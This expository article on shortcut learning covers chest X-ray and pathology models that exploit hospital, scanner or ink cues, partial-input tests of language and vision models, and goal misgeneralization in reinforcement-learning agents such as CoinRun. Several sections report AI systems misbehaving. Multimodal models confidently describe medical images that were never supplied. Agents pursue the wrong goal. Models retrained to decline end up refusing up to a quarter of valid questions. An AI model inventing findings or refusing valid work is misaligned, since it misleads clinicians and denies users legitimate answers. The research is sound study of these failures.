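The patients of a particular hospital are one such group. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. They trained models on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital, or from both, and kept those from Indiana University's network for external testing. The share of X-rays labelled pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. The table gives the AUC of each model on each test set.

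| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had a high AUC of 0.931 on the internal test, which pooled patients from both. But on the patients of either hospital alone, it did about as well as the network trained only there. A model can also score well on the pooled test by telling the two hospitals apart, because nearly all the pneumonia cases were at Mount Sinai. Judging from the paper's figures, Mount Sinai supplied about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test set and 20% of the X-rays without pneumonia. A rule that ranks patients by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, would then have an AUC of ½ + (0.92 − 0.20)/2 = 0.86. Zech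 and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

Pooling may still have helped at Indiana, where the network trained on both hospitals did better than the other two networks. But Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. The pooled network's internal score of 0.931 overestimated its performance at Indiana, where it scored 0.815.

Zech and colleagues trained a network solely to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Heatmaps of the regions that most influenced the network often highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Other parts of the image also revealed the hospital, so covering the token would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions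 each, an average of 36 regions per X-ray were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

This shows that the cue was available, but not that the pneumonia networks used it. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues trained a network on each of five groups of 20,000 patients. In every group, half the patients came from each hospital and 5% overall had pneumonia. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

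| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks' internal performance improved as the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, but their performance in Indiana did not improve. It even seems to have fallen, although the confidence intervals overlap. This was a structural conflict, because in the unbalanced groups the hospital carried information about the diagnosis that the lungs did not.

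The network trained on the balanced group performed about as well at a new site, Indiana (AUC 0.732), as it did internally (0.739). It had the same design as the others and was trained on the same number of patients from the same hospitals. The only difference was that knowing the hospital no longer helped. Its internal score was the lowest of the five, so a developer choosing by that score would have rejected it first. However, the 95% confidence interval at Indiana is wide, from 0.645 to 0.819, and an AUC of 0.73 is modest for a diagnostic tool.

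### Scanner signatures

Shortcuts can exist even when a model is trained and used at a single hospital. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, with no mistakes on more than 6,000 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand after the experiment.

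Even two scanners of the same model can leave different traces in their images. *Medical AI Exploits Hardware Signatures To Fake Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) describes a *Scientific Reports* study of photoacoustic imaging, which uses light and ultrasound to image blood vessels. The researchers used images from four devices in two studies of peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs. Their networks identified which device had produced each image with 100% accuracy.

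The researchers also varied how strongly the device correlated with the patient's health in the training data, much as Zech and colleagues had varied the share of pneumonia at each hospital. When the two were correlated, the disease classifiers used the device as a shortcut. Four devices are too few to show how common such signatures are, but the result matters for any new kind of scan. Early studies are often small and use few machines, so one machine could easily scan most of the sick patients.

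### Ink beside a mole

Doctors can also add a cue by hand, as when they draw ink marks around suspicious lesions. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how purple surgical ink affected a network that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They used three sets of magnified skin photographs, each covering 130 lesions of the type that includes moles and melanomas.

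Because the researchers already suspected the ink, they could measure its effect on the diagnosis without using heatmaps to search for a cue. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) reports that the ink raised the network's melanoma scores for harmless moles, which produced more false alarms. The network that Winkler and colleagues tested was already approved as a medical device in Europe, so the approval process had not prevented the problem.

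This failure can happen even without a new hospital, if a clinic starts marking moles before photographing them. The clinic could avoid it by taking the photograph first. The traces a scanner leaves in an image are harder to avoid because they may be spread across the whole picture.

### COVID-19 X-rays from two sources

In the pneumonia study, the hospital was a strong but imperfect guide to the diagnosis. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained networks on X-rays of infected patients from one collection and uninfected patients from another, so the source of an X-ray always revealed the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive X-rays, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published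 the study in 2021.

Their networks did very well on held-out X-rays from this dataset but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish X-rays, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positives and negatives came from the same region. These networks also did well on held-out X-rays from their own dataset but poorly on the first one. The Spanish negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

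DeGrave and colleagues looked for other explanations of the drop. Smaller and simpler networks did no better. Differences in labelling could also have caused the drop, because X-rays printed in scientific papers usually show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and some infected patients may have had normal-looking lungs. They therefore counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The drop remained, which left spurious cues as the best explanation.

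The researchers used three methods to identify the cues. Saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influenced the output, sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted left-right markers, arrows or the edges of the image. The researchers also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but it also added or removed markers and altered the borders. The COVID-19 networks reliably changed their diagnosis when given the altered images.

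Neither method separates the effect of a marker from that of the rest of the image, so the researchers also edited X-rays directly. They swapped the left-right markers of a positive and a negative X-ray and compared the effect with swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. The new marker multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative patient, and only four random patches had a larger effect. For the positive patient, the new marker divided the odds by almost 300, and no random patch had a larger effect. Moving the shoulders to the top of another negative X-ray, where they tended to be in positive ones, also raised the odds sharply.

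These edits are the most direct evidence that the networks used the markers and the position of the shoulders. The numbers come from only a few images, so they do not show how much the networks' overall performance depended on each cue.

In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that changing the network's architecture had a limited effect, while collecting better data had a large one. He and DeGrave recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. The results from Zech and colleagues' balanced group suggest why this would help, but they also show that the hospitals need similar shares of positive cases.

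Developers can also check a dataset before training a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detector networks, each built to pick up one kind of cue, such as image sharpness. If a detector can separate positive from negative cases, its cue is a possible shortcut. The detectors found usable differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset computer scientists assembled, but none in three datasets medical professionals curated. Finding no differences rules out only the cues the detectors were built to find.

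### When a drop has another cause

A model may do worse at a new hospital without having learned any shortcut, because even the intended rule can do worse there.

The effect of a difference in prevalence is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a model catches 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 80% of other patients. About 70% of its alarms are correct at a hospital where 34% of patients have pneumonia, but only about 4% are correct at one where 1% have it. Its AUC is the same at both hospitals if sick patients look the same at both and so do healthy patients. Its predicted risks may also be too high or too low for the new hospital, but developers can often correct this by adjusting the risks to local data. Zech and colleagues saw badly miscalibrated risks when they moved networks between the NIH and Mount Sinai.

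Patients at one hospital may also be harder to diagnose than patients at another. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Even a model that looks only at the lungs will make more mistakes on blurred or badly positioned X-rays, because they contain less information about the lungs. If radiologists also do worse on the same X-rays, poor image quality is a more likely explanation than a shortcut.

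In pathology, where models examine tissue slides, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* lists staining, slice thickness, the scanner and image compression among the reasons performance falls at new sites. Some of these differences remove information and others can serve as shortcuts, so the list alone does not explain any particular drop. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* reports robustness weaknesses in all 20 large pretrained models it tested, with substantial differences between them.

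Labelling standards can also differ between hospitals. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays counted a case as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the one used for the other two datasets. A model could therefore give the same sensible answer for two similar X-rays and be marked right at one hospital and wrong at the other. Laboratories also use different tests for the same molecular feature of a tumour, and the tests sometimes disagree. Zech and colleagues add that performance can rise at a new site, for example if the training hospital's labels were unreliable and a doctor chose clear cases for the external test.

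### Shortcuts that work at the next hospital too

External validation can also miss a shortcut, because some cues predict the disease at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at both new and familiar hospitals. If more men than women tested positive at both, a network could use sex to predict COVID-19 and pass the external test. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, which is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. A model that relies on the tube could do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients arriving in the emergency department, who need the diagnosis most.

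Testing within subgroups can reveal such cues. Researchers group patients by the suspected cue, so that it no longer varies within a group, and measure performance in each group separately. Muhammad Dawood and Fayyaz Minhas led a large study of this type, *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* and described in the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026). The study examined models that use microscope images to predict a tumour's biomarkers, the molecular features that help doctors choose a treatment. Such models could be faster and cheaper than molecular tests. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions*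 (2026).

One of the biomarkers was a mutation in the gene BRAF. It often occurs together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign that the tumour's cells repair their DNA poorly. A model can therefore predict the mutation by detecting MSI. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 tumours have MSI and half of those have the mutation, compared with 5% of the other 800. A model that detects MSI perfectly, but uses no other information about BRAF, would put 100 of the 140 tumours with the mutation and 100 of the 860 without the mutation in its high-risk group. By the formula above, its AUC is ½ + (0.71 − 0.12)/2 = 0.80 overall, but 0.5 both among tumours with MSI and among those without it.

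The models in the Warwick study performed substantially worse when the researchers looked only at tumours with MSI, or only at high-grade breast cancers. Grade is a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks. Pathologists already record the grade, and on some tasks predictions from it alone had accuracy scores of about 75%, compared with just over 80% for the models.

The fall in performance within subgroups is strong evidence that the models relied on related features, but it may overstate how much of their performance was spurious. If a mutation makes a tumour grow more abnormally, a higher grade is a real effect of the mutation, and comparing only tumours of the same grade removes some legitimate evidence along with the shortcut. This objection is weaker for BRAF and MSI, because a model that recognises one of these biomarkers has not necessarily detected the other.

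*Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a review of 110 studies published up to March 2026, concludes that ordinary slides contain molecular information that models can extract. This is compatible with the Warwick results, because a slide that reveals a tumour's grade or MSI also provides indirect evidence about its other biomarkers. That evidence may be good enough for deciding which tumours to send for molecular testing first, a use the Warwick researchers accept. It is not good enough for choosing a drug, because the model will be wrong for patients whose biomarkers do not follow the usual pattern.

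Models can also be less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. SciTechDaily describes a 2025 study led by Harvard Medical School, *Contrastive learning enhances fairness in pathology artificial intelligence systems*, which tested four pathology models on slides from 20 types of cancer. Accuracy differed by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. For example, the models had trouble distinguishing types of lung cancer in African American patients and in men. They could also extract demographic information from the slides, which pathologists cannot normally do.

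A model can be less accurate for some groups without using a demographic shortcut. The researchers found that some groups had supplied too few training slides and that some cancers were rarer in certain groups, either of which could lower accuracy. But some gaps in accuracy remained when the groups had similar numbers of slides. The models also seemed to rely on signs of mutations that are more common in some populations than in others, which fails for patients whose cancer lacks the mutation.

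The researchers then changed the training so that the models put more weight on differences between cancers and less on differences between demographic groups. The gaps shrank by about 88%, which supports their view that demographic cues had caused much of the problem. A gap can also shrink because accuracy falls for the better-served group, so a hospital considering such a model should check each group's accuracy as well as the gap.

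## Language and multimodal models: right answers without the intended evidence

The Warwick researchers exposed a shortcut by comparing only tumours that shared a suspected cue, so they had to identify the right cue in advance. A partial-input test doesn't require this. Researchers remove the evidence that a task is supposed to require, such as the image in a question about an image, and measure how much of the score remains. If a model still does much better than chance, the rest of the input must contain information about the answer.

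Suppose a model answers 80% of five-option questions correctly with the image and 60% without it. Random guessing would score 20%, so the model gets 40 of its 60 points above chance without the image. The 80% score is therefore weak evidence that it can interpret images. The model may still use the image when it has one, just as a radiologist who can often guess the diagnosis from the patient's history may still look carefully at the scan.

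### Half of a sentence pair

The best-known partial-input test comes from natural language inference, the task behind the HANS test. The task should require both sentences of a pair, but in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues gave a classifier only the second sentence, and it did well above chance.

This happened because workers were given a first sentence and had to write a second one to fit each label. Adding "not" is a quick way to write a contradiction, so the second sentence often contained clues to its label. An annotation artifact is a regularity like this that the people who write or label the examples leave in the data.

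### Fake news without the news

The classifiers in that work are now mainly of historical interest, but the test is still useful. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) applied it to a popular collection of real and fake news on which published classifiers routinely score above 98%. The collection contains 21,417 real articles from Reuters and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged.

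Verma scored classifiers mainly by F1, which is close to 1 only if a classifier finds nearly all the fake articles and raises few false alarms. A classifier given only each article's subject label, not its text, had a perfect F1 of 1.000 because every real article had one of two labels and the fake articles had six others.

Developers can easily delete the subject label, but that does not solve the problem. The word "Reuters" appeared in 99% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones. In addition, 19% of the test articles had exact copies in the training set. Removing the agency's name and the duplicates lowered F1 only from 0.994 to 0.981. Even after Verma deleted the 1,000 words that most influenced the classifier, F1 was 0.926. The remaining cue was house style throughout the text, such as an agency's way of attributing quotations or a website's image captions.

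Verma then trained classifiers mostly on articles about US politics and tested them on other subjects, with world news as the real articles. The F1 score of the best simple word-counting classifier fell from 0.991 to 0.807. Much of that drop occurred because only 12% of the new test articles were fake, compared with 46% before. Correcting for this difference raised the score to 0.943.

DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, did better than the word counter on the random split (0.999) but much worse on the new subjects. Its F1 there was 0.259, because it labelled almost everything fake, and the correction raised it only to 0.689. On validation articles about the training subjects, it had scored 0.9995. Retraining with five random seeds gave the same pattern each time. The publishers' styles had hardly changed over time, and both classifiers did almost as well on later articles as on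 the random split, so testing on later articles would not have revealed the problem.

Verma also tested the classifiers on LIAR, a separate set of political statements rated by fact-checkers. The classifiers' AUCs were 0.54 to 0.57, and none was more accurate than a rule that always answers "real". The difference in length may partly explain this failure, because LIAR's statements average 18 words and the news articles average 415.

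Verma argues that the data cannot distinguish a rule based on truth from one based on the publisher, because no publisher supplied both real and fake articles. Checking a claim usually requires outside evidence, so a model that sees only the text would probably score well below 99% if it used only legitimate clues. The most accurate rule on this collection therefore has to use the publisher's style as well. A better collection would include true and false articles from the same publisher, and Verma suggests using articles that an outlet later corrected or retracted.

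### Questions about missing images

Many current models accept images as well as text. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked such models questions like "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching an X-ray. They call an answer a mirage if the model responds as though it had seen the image and expresses no doubt. Their test has 200 questions in 20 categories, from medical scans to paintings. They tested 12 models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, according to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*.

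On average, the models produced mirages, describing images that were missing, for more than 60% of the questions. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The invented details were specific. For example, when asked to identify the tissue on the same missing slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

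The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. It reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than normal findings. The prompts misled the model by stating that an image was attached, but hospital software could do the same by accident if an upload failed.

Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The table shows results for the three models and three benchmarks with the most detailed figures. MicroVQA has questions about microscope images, MedXpertQA-MM has expert medical questions, and MMMU-Pro covers 30 academic subjects. Guessing would score 20% on the first two and 25% on MMMU-Pro. The last column shows accuracy with images on the questions that none of the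 three models had answered correctly without images.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | With images, filtered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
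| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

All nine scores without images are well above chance, even on MMMU-Pro, whose developers had tried to remove questions that text-only models could answer. Asadi and colleagues also state that in every case, the model's accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. By their own counts, this is false for Gemini 3 Pro on two benchmarks. On MicroVQA, for example, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

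The share of accuracy that a model keeps without images also overstates what it can do with text alone, because it includes correct guesses. On a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with images and 50% by guessing without them keeps 71% of its accuracy, even though it uses nothing in the text. Subtracting the chance score from both results corrects for this. GPT-5.1 then keeps 57% of its advantage over guessing on MicroVQA, instead of 71% of its accuracy, and Gemini 3 Pro keeps 25% instead of 47%.

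Models may do better without images than the usual screening suggests. Benchmark developers often look for questions that don't require the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 was less accurate under that instruction than when the researchers simply left the image out. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy with the instruction was lower in 23 subjects, higher in 5 and the same in 2. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model uses additional hidden patterns when it proceeds as if the image were there. The change in wording alone may explain the result, since any rewording can affect a model's answers, but either way the usual screening misses some questions that a model can answer from the text.

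A later experiment applied the idea behind the sentence-pair test to chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Training on the benchmark's own questions gave the small model an advantage, but the result is still clear evidence against the benchmark, because a model that cannot process images got the best score.

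### What a model does when it has the image

The X-ray experiment shows that a benchmark can be weak, but not how a multimodal model uses an X-ray. Asadi and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim that models never use images. Their benchmark prompts also required the models to choose an answer, so a model that guessed correctly without the image was still following instructions.

Their counts suggest that Gemini 3 Pro used the images a great deal. The filter removed 802 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions. Gemini 3 Pro had answered 335 of the removed questions (42%) correctly without images. Its accuracy on the full and filtered benchmarks implies that it answered about 82% of them correctly with images. A question that one model can guess from the text may therefore still test another model's vision.

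The filter also removes many questions by luck. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time, or 58% with four options. The filter removed 74% to 77% of each benchmark. The surviving questions are those where every model's best guess from the text was wrong, so a model that reads the image only some of the time will do worse on them than on ordinary questions. The low scores in the last column therefore do not measure visual ability by themselves. Asadi and colleagues recommend the filtered scores only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering, and even those comparisons can be fragile. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 on the filtered MMMU-Pro by about five questions out of 428.

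If a model gives the same answer to a single question with and without the image, it may have ignored the image, or the image may have confirmed what the text already suggested. The output alone cannot show whether the model used the image, so *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats such comparisons only as a proxy.

Replacing the image is more informative than removing it. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) paired each question with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same general kind and one of a different kind. The questions covered ten domains, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames. The correct image added 77.3 percentage points of accuracy in one domain and 1.2 in another, so no single figure can describe how much multimodal models depend on images.

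Ahmed and colleagues also found that, before any special training, their models produced mirages for 45% to 88% of the black and wrong images. A better benchmark would not remove this problem. A model might use the right image well but still invent findings when a hospital's software sends the wrong scan, and ordinary benchmark accuracy measures only how well it uses the right image.

### Why training leaves room for mirages

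Ahmed and colleagues explain mirages by what the training loss rewards. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. Write H(A | Q) for the uncertainty about the answer that remains when someone knows the question, and H(A | Q, V) for what remains when they also know the image. With the usual loss, the best model that ignores the image is worse than the best model overall by exactly

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

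the information that the image adds to the question.

Suppose the answer is yes or no and the image always determines which. If the question gives no hint, a model that ignores the image has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the model can be 90% sure from the question alone, and is right 90% of the time, its loss falls to 0.33. At 99%, the loss is only 0.06. A model that reads the image still has a lower loss, so minimizing the loss does not conflict with using the image. But Ahmed and colleagues suggest that pretraining on text lets a model learn from the question sooner than from the image, and that gradient starvation then slows learning from the image.

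A separate gap in training explains why models answer questions when the image is missing. Ordinary training data pairs every question with its proper image, so the loss does not depend on how the model responds to a blank or mismatched one. Training is therefore underspecified for such inputs and can produce a model that declines to answer or one that invents an answer.

Ahmed and colleagues filled this gap by adding blank and wrong images to the training data, paired with responses that decline to answer. On 1,000 held-out questions, the mirage rate fell from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten base models, some trained with several seeds. Mirages on blank images disappeared, and most of the rest involved wrong images of the same kind as the right one. Training on general refusals did not have this effect.

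Retraining also made the models decline some questions that had the right image. When one model was trained with four random seeds, it declined between 3.5% and 25% of these questions, depending on the seed. A developer who tested only how often the model avoided mirages could easily choose a version that refuses a quarter of valid questions.

### Sentence structure and cues in post-training

Language models can also use sentence structure as an unintended cue. Shaib and colleagues (2025) reported in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that models learn to associate sentence structure with subject matter. If most geography questions in the training data have the form "Where is Paris located?", a model could take that structure as a sign that the answer is a country. One way to test this is to keep the structure but replace the words until the question makes no sense. If the model still names a country,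 it has answered without the evidence the question should have supplied.

Developers may introduce other cues after pretraining, when they train a model to follow instructions and give better answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference methods instead use judgements about which answers are good. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) compares a better answer with a worse one, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses answers individually rated as good or bad.

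*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale, compared how these three methods cope with spurious cues. The researchers built artificial tasks in mathematical reasoning, following instructions with constraints, and answering questions about a document, and set the level of spurious correlation in the training data to 10% or 90%. Models often, but not always, did worse at 90%. The two preference methods were relatively robust in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on complex tasks that depended heavily on context.

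Because the results were mixed, developers have no reason to expect that switching methods will remove a shortcut. The tasks were also artificial, so the study cannot show how often such cues affect the large, varied datasets companies use in post-training.

### When the training data includes much of the internet

"In-distribution" is hard to define for a general-purpose language model, because its training data and the tasks people give it don't come from a single collection. Web pages that developers kept out of pretraining would be in-distribution, but how well a model predicts them is a poor guide to its accuracy on medical questions. A medical benchmark comes from a different source, yet the training data may include its questions, discussions of them or thousands of similar examples.

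The same benchmark can therefore be in-distribution for one model and out-of-distribution for another. If a company does not publish its training data, outsiders cannot tell which, and they cannot easily separate contamination from shortcuts. Verma could do so for the news articles because the whole collection was public, and found that removing the duplicates lowered F1 by 0.7 points. Asadi and colleagues could not inspect the commercial models' training data. They found that naming a benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy when it was given no images, which could mean that the model had seen the test questions or had only learned what that benchmark's questions tend to look like.

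Language models can answer even newly written questions correctly without the evidence they are meant to use. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used a program called CLADDER to generate 9,866 new yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% of them correctly when it could reason before answering. The researchers then removed the background conditions and the description of which variables affect which others. Formal causal reasoning requires this information, but the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers removed some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

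The program that writes the questions also introduces patterns. Many questions give several probabilities and ask whether an action would make an outcome more likely, and comparing the first two numbers nearly always gives the right answer. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on features such as the length of the question, the presence of certain words and which number was larger, and it scored 87%.

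A model can't answer new questions from the same program by recalling stored answers, but it can still use patterns it learned from older questions. Many copies of CLADDER data are public. Four open models that had probably not seen the data scored between 52% and 64%, and all scored above 80% after training on 2,000 examples. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the leading models have most likely learned the same kind of superficial pattern.

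Some of their results fit that explanation poorly. The answers to questions about collider bias depend only on whether the wording is positive or negative. The random forest got all of these right, but GPT-5.6 Sol got only 70% even with reasoning. On questions about what would have happened under fixed rules, the random forest did no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94%. Allowing GPT-5.2 to reason raised its overall score from 76% to 92%, although this setting does not change what the model has learned. The small effect of removing the causal description is also ambiguous, because an expert who saw two probabilities and no description of the other variables would probably compare the two numbers too.

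Clarke and colleagues also tested the leading models on CounterBench, a similar benchmark from another team, and all scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where chance is 50%. They take this as evidence that success on CLADDER does not generalise. But a random forest trained only on CLADDER scored 79% on CounterBench, so superficial patterns did carry over, and models that had learned them should have benefited. When models of such different ability all score at chance, researchers should check the prompts and the answer key before drawing conclusions about reasoning.

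Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping the program and its questions private, or comparing every language model with a simple classifier trained on the public data. The comparison is most useful when made separately for each type of question. GPT-5.5's 94% on questions about fixed rules is much better evidence of reasoning than its 99.6% on questions about average effects, where the random forest scored 97%.

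## Agents and reward models: equal training scores, different objectives

When a shortcut fails in a classifier or question-answering model, the model gives a wrong answer. An agent, which is a system that takes a series of actions such as moves in a video game, can also learn a rule that matched the intended one only in training. It may then follow the wrong rule skilfully.

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Developers score the policy by its average reward instead of its accuracy, and two policies can earn the same reward in training but pursue different objectives outside it.

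### A coin at the end of every level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for measuring how well agents handle unfamiliar levels. The agent starts at the far left, has to get past obstacles, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so researchers can always test on new ones, but the coin is at the far right in those too. Testing on more levels therefore can't distinguish an agent that learned to collect the coin from one that learned to go to the right-hand end, because both earn the same reward.

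Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels and tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still got past the obstacles and reached the end but generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its abilities under a distribution shift but pursues the wrong goal. The reward was specified correctly, since the agents had earned it only for collecting coins. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses CoinRun to distinguish this failure from goal misspecification, in which the training objective does not capture what people want.

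Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and counted the coins. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with random coin placement. An agent that runs to the right hits many coins by accident, so this rate is weak evidence that it had learned the intended goal. A baseline that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got the coin in 55.50% of levels. With this many levels, the gap of 3.63 points is too large to be luck, but Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent was probably just better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, and so ran into more coins. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

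Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made a cleaner comparison by hiding the coin from their own trained agent, which left its skill at avoiding obstacles unchanged. The agent earned almost the same reward as when the coin was visible.

Such an agent might be heading for the wall at the end rather than for the end itself. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting agents pass through the wall. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the same goal.

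The agents behaved this way across several random seeds, so retraining with new seeds would not have revealed the problem. The training levels left the goal underspecified, but training produced the same behaviour each time, as simplicity bias would predict. Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a maze game, however, agents trained to find cheese near one corner kept relying on its location until the training levels placed it across quite a large area. A developer can't easily tell beforehand how much variety will be enough.

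Someone also has to think of varying the coin's position. Armstrong and colleagues tested an algorithm meant to remove this need. It used unlabelled pictures from the new levels to produce two candidate goals, and a person picked the right one. After further training on the new levels, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. The evidence comes from a single game, and other researchers cannot easily check it because the algorithm is proprietary.

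*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes choosing an agent's training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the policy earns. A policy that always runs right has no regret on an ordinary CoinRun level, where the coin is at the right-hand end, but high regret when the coin is elsewhere. Training to minimise the largest regret therefore favours levels that distinguish running right from reaching the coin, if the level generator can produce them.

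### Following the wrong guide

Researchers made the CoinRun failure possible by deliberately moving the coin, but Shah and colleagues found another case in an existing agent. It had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and it received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

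Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too and did far worse than a random policy, even though its input included its past rewards, which gave it the information it needed to notice the mistake. The agent could still find its way around a world full of obstacles. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it lost this ability and got stuck in one place.

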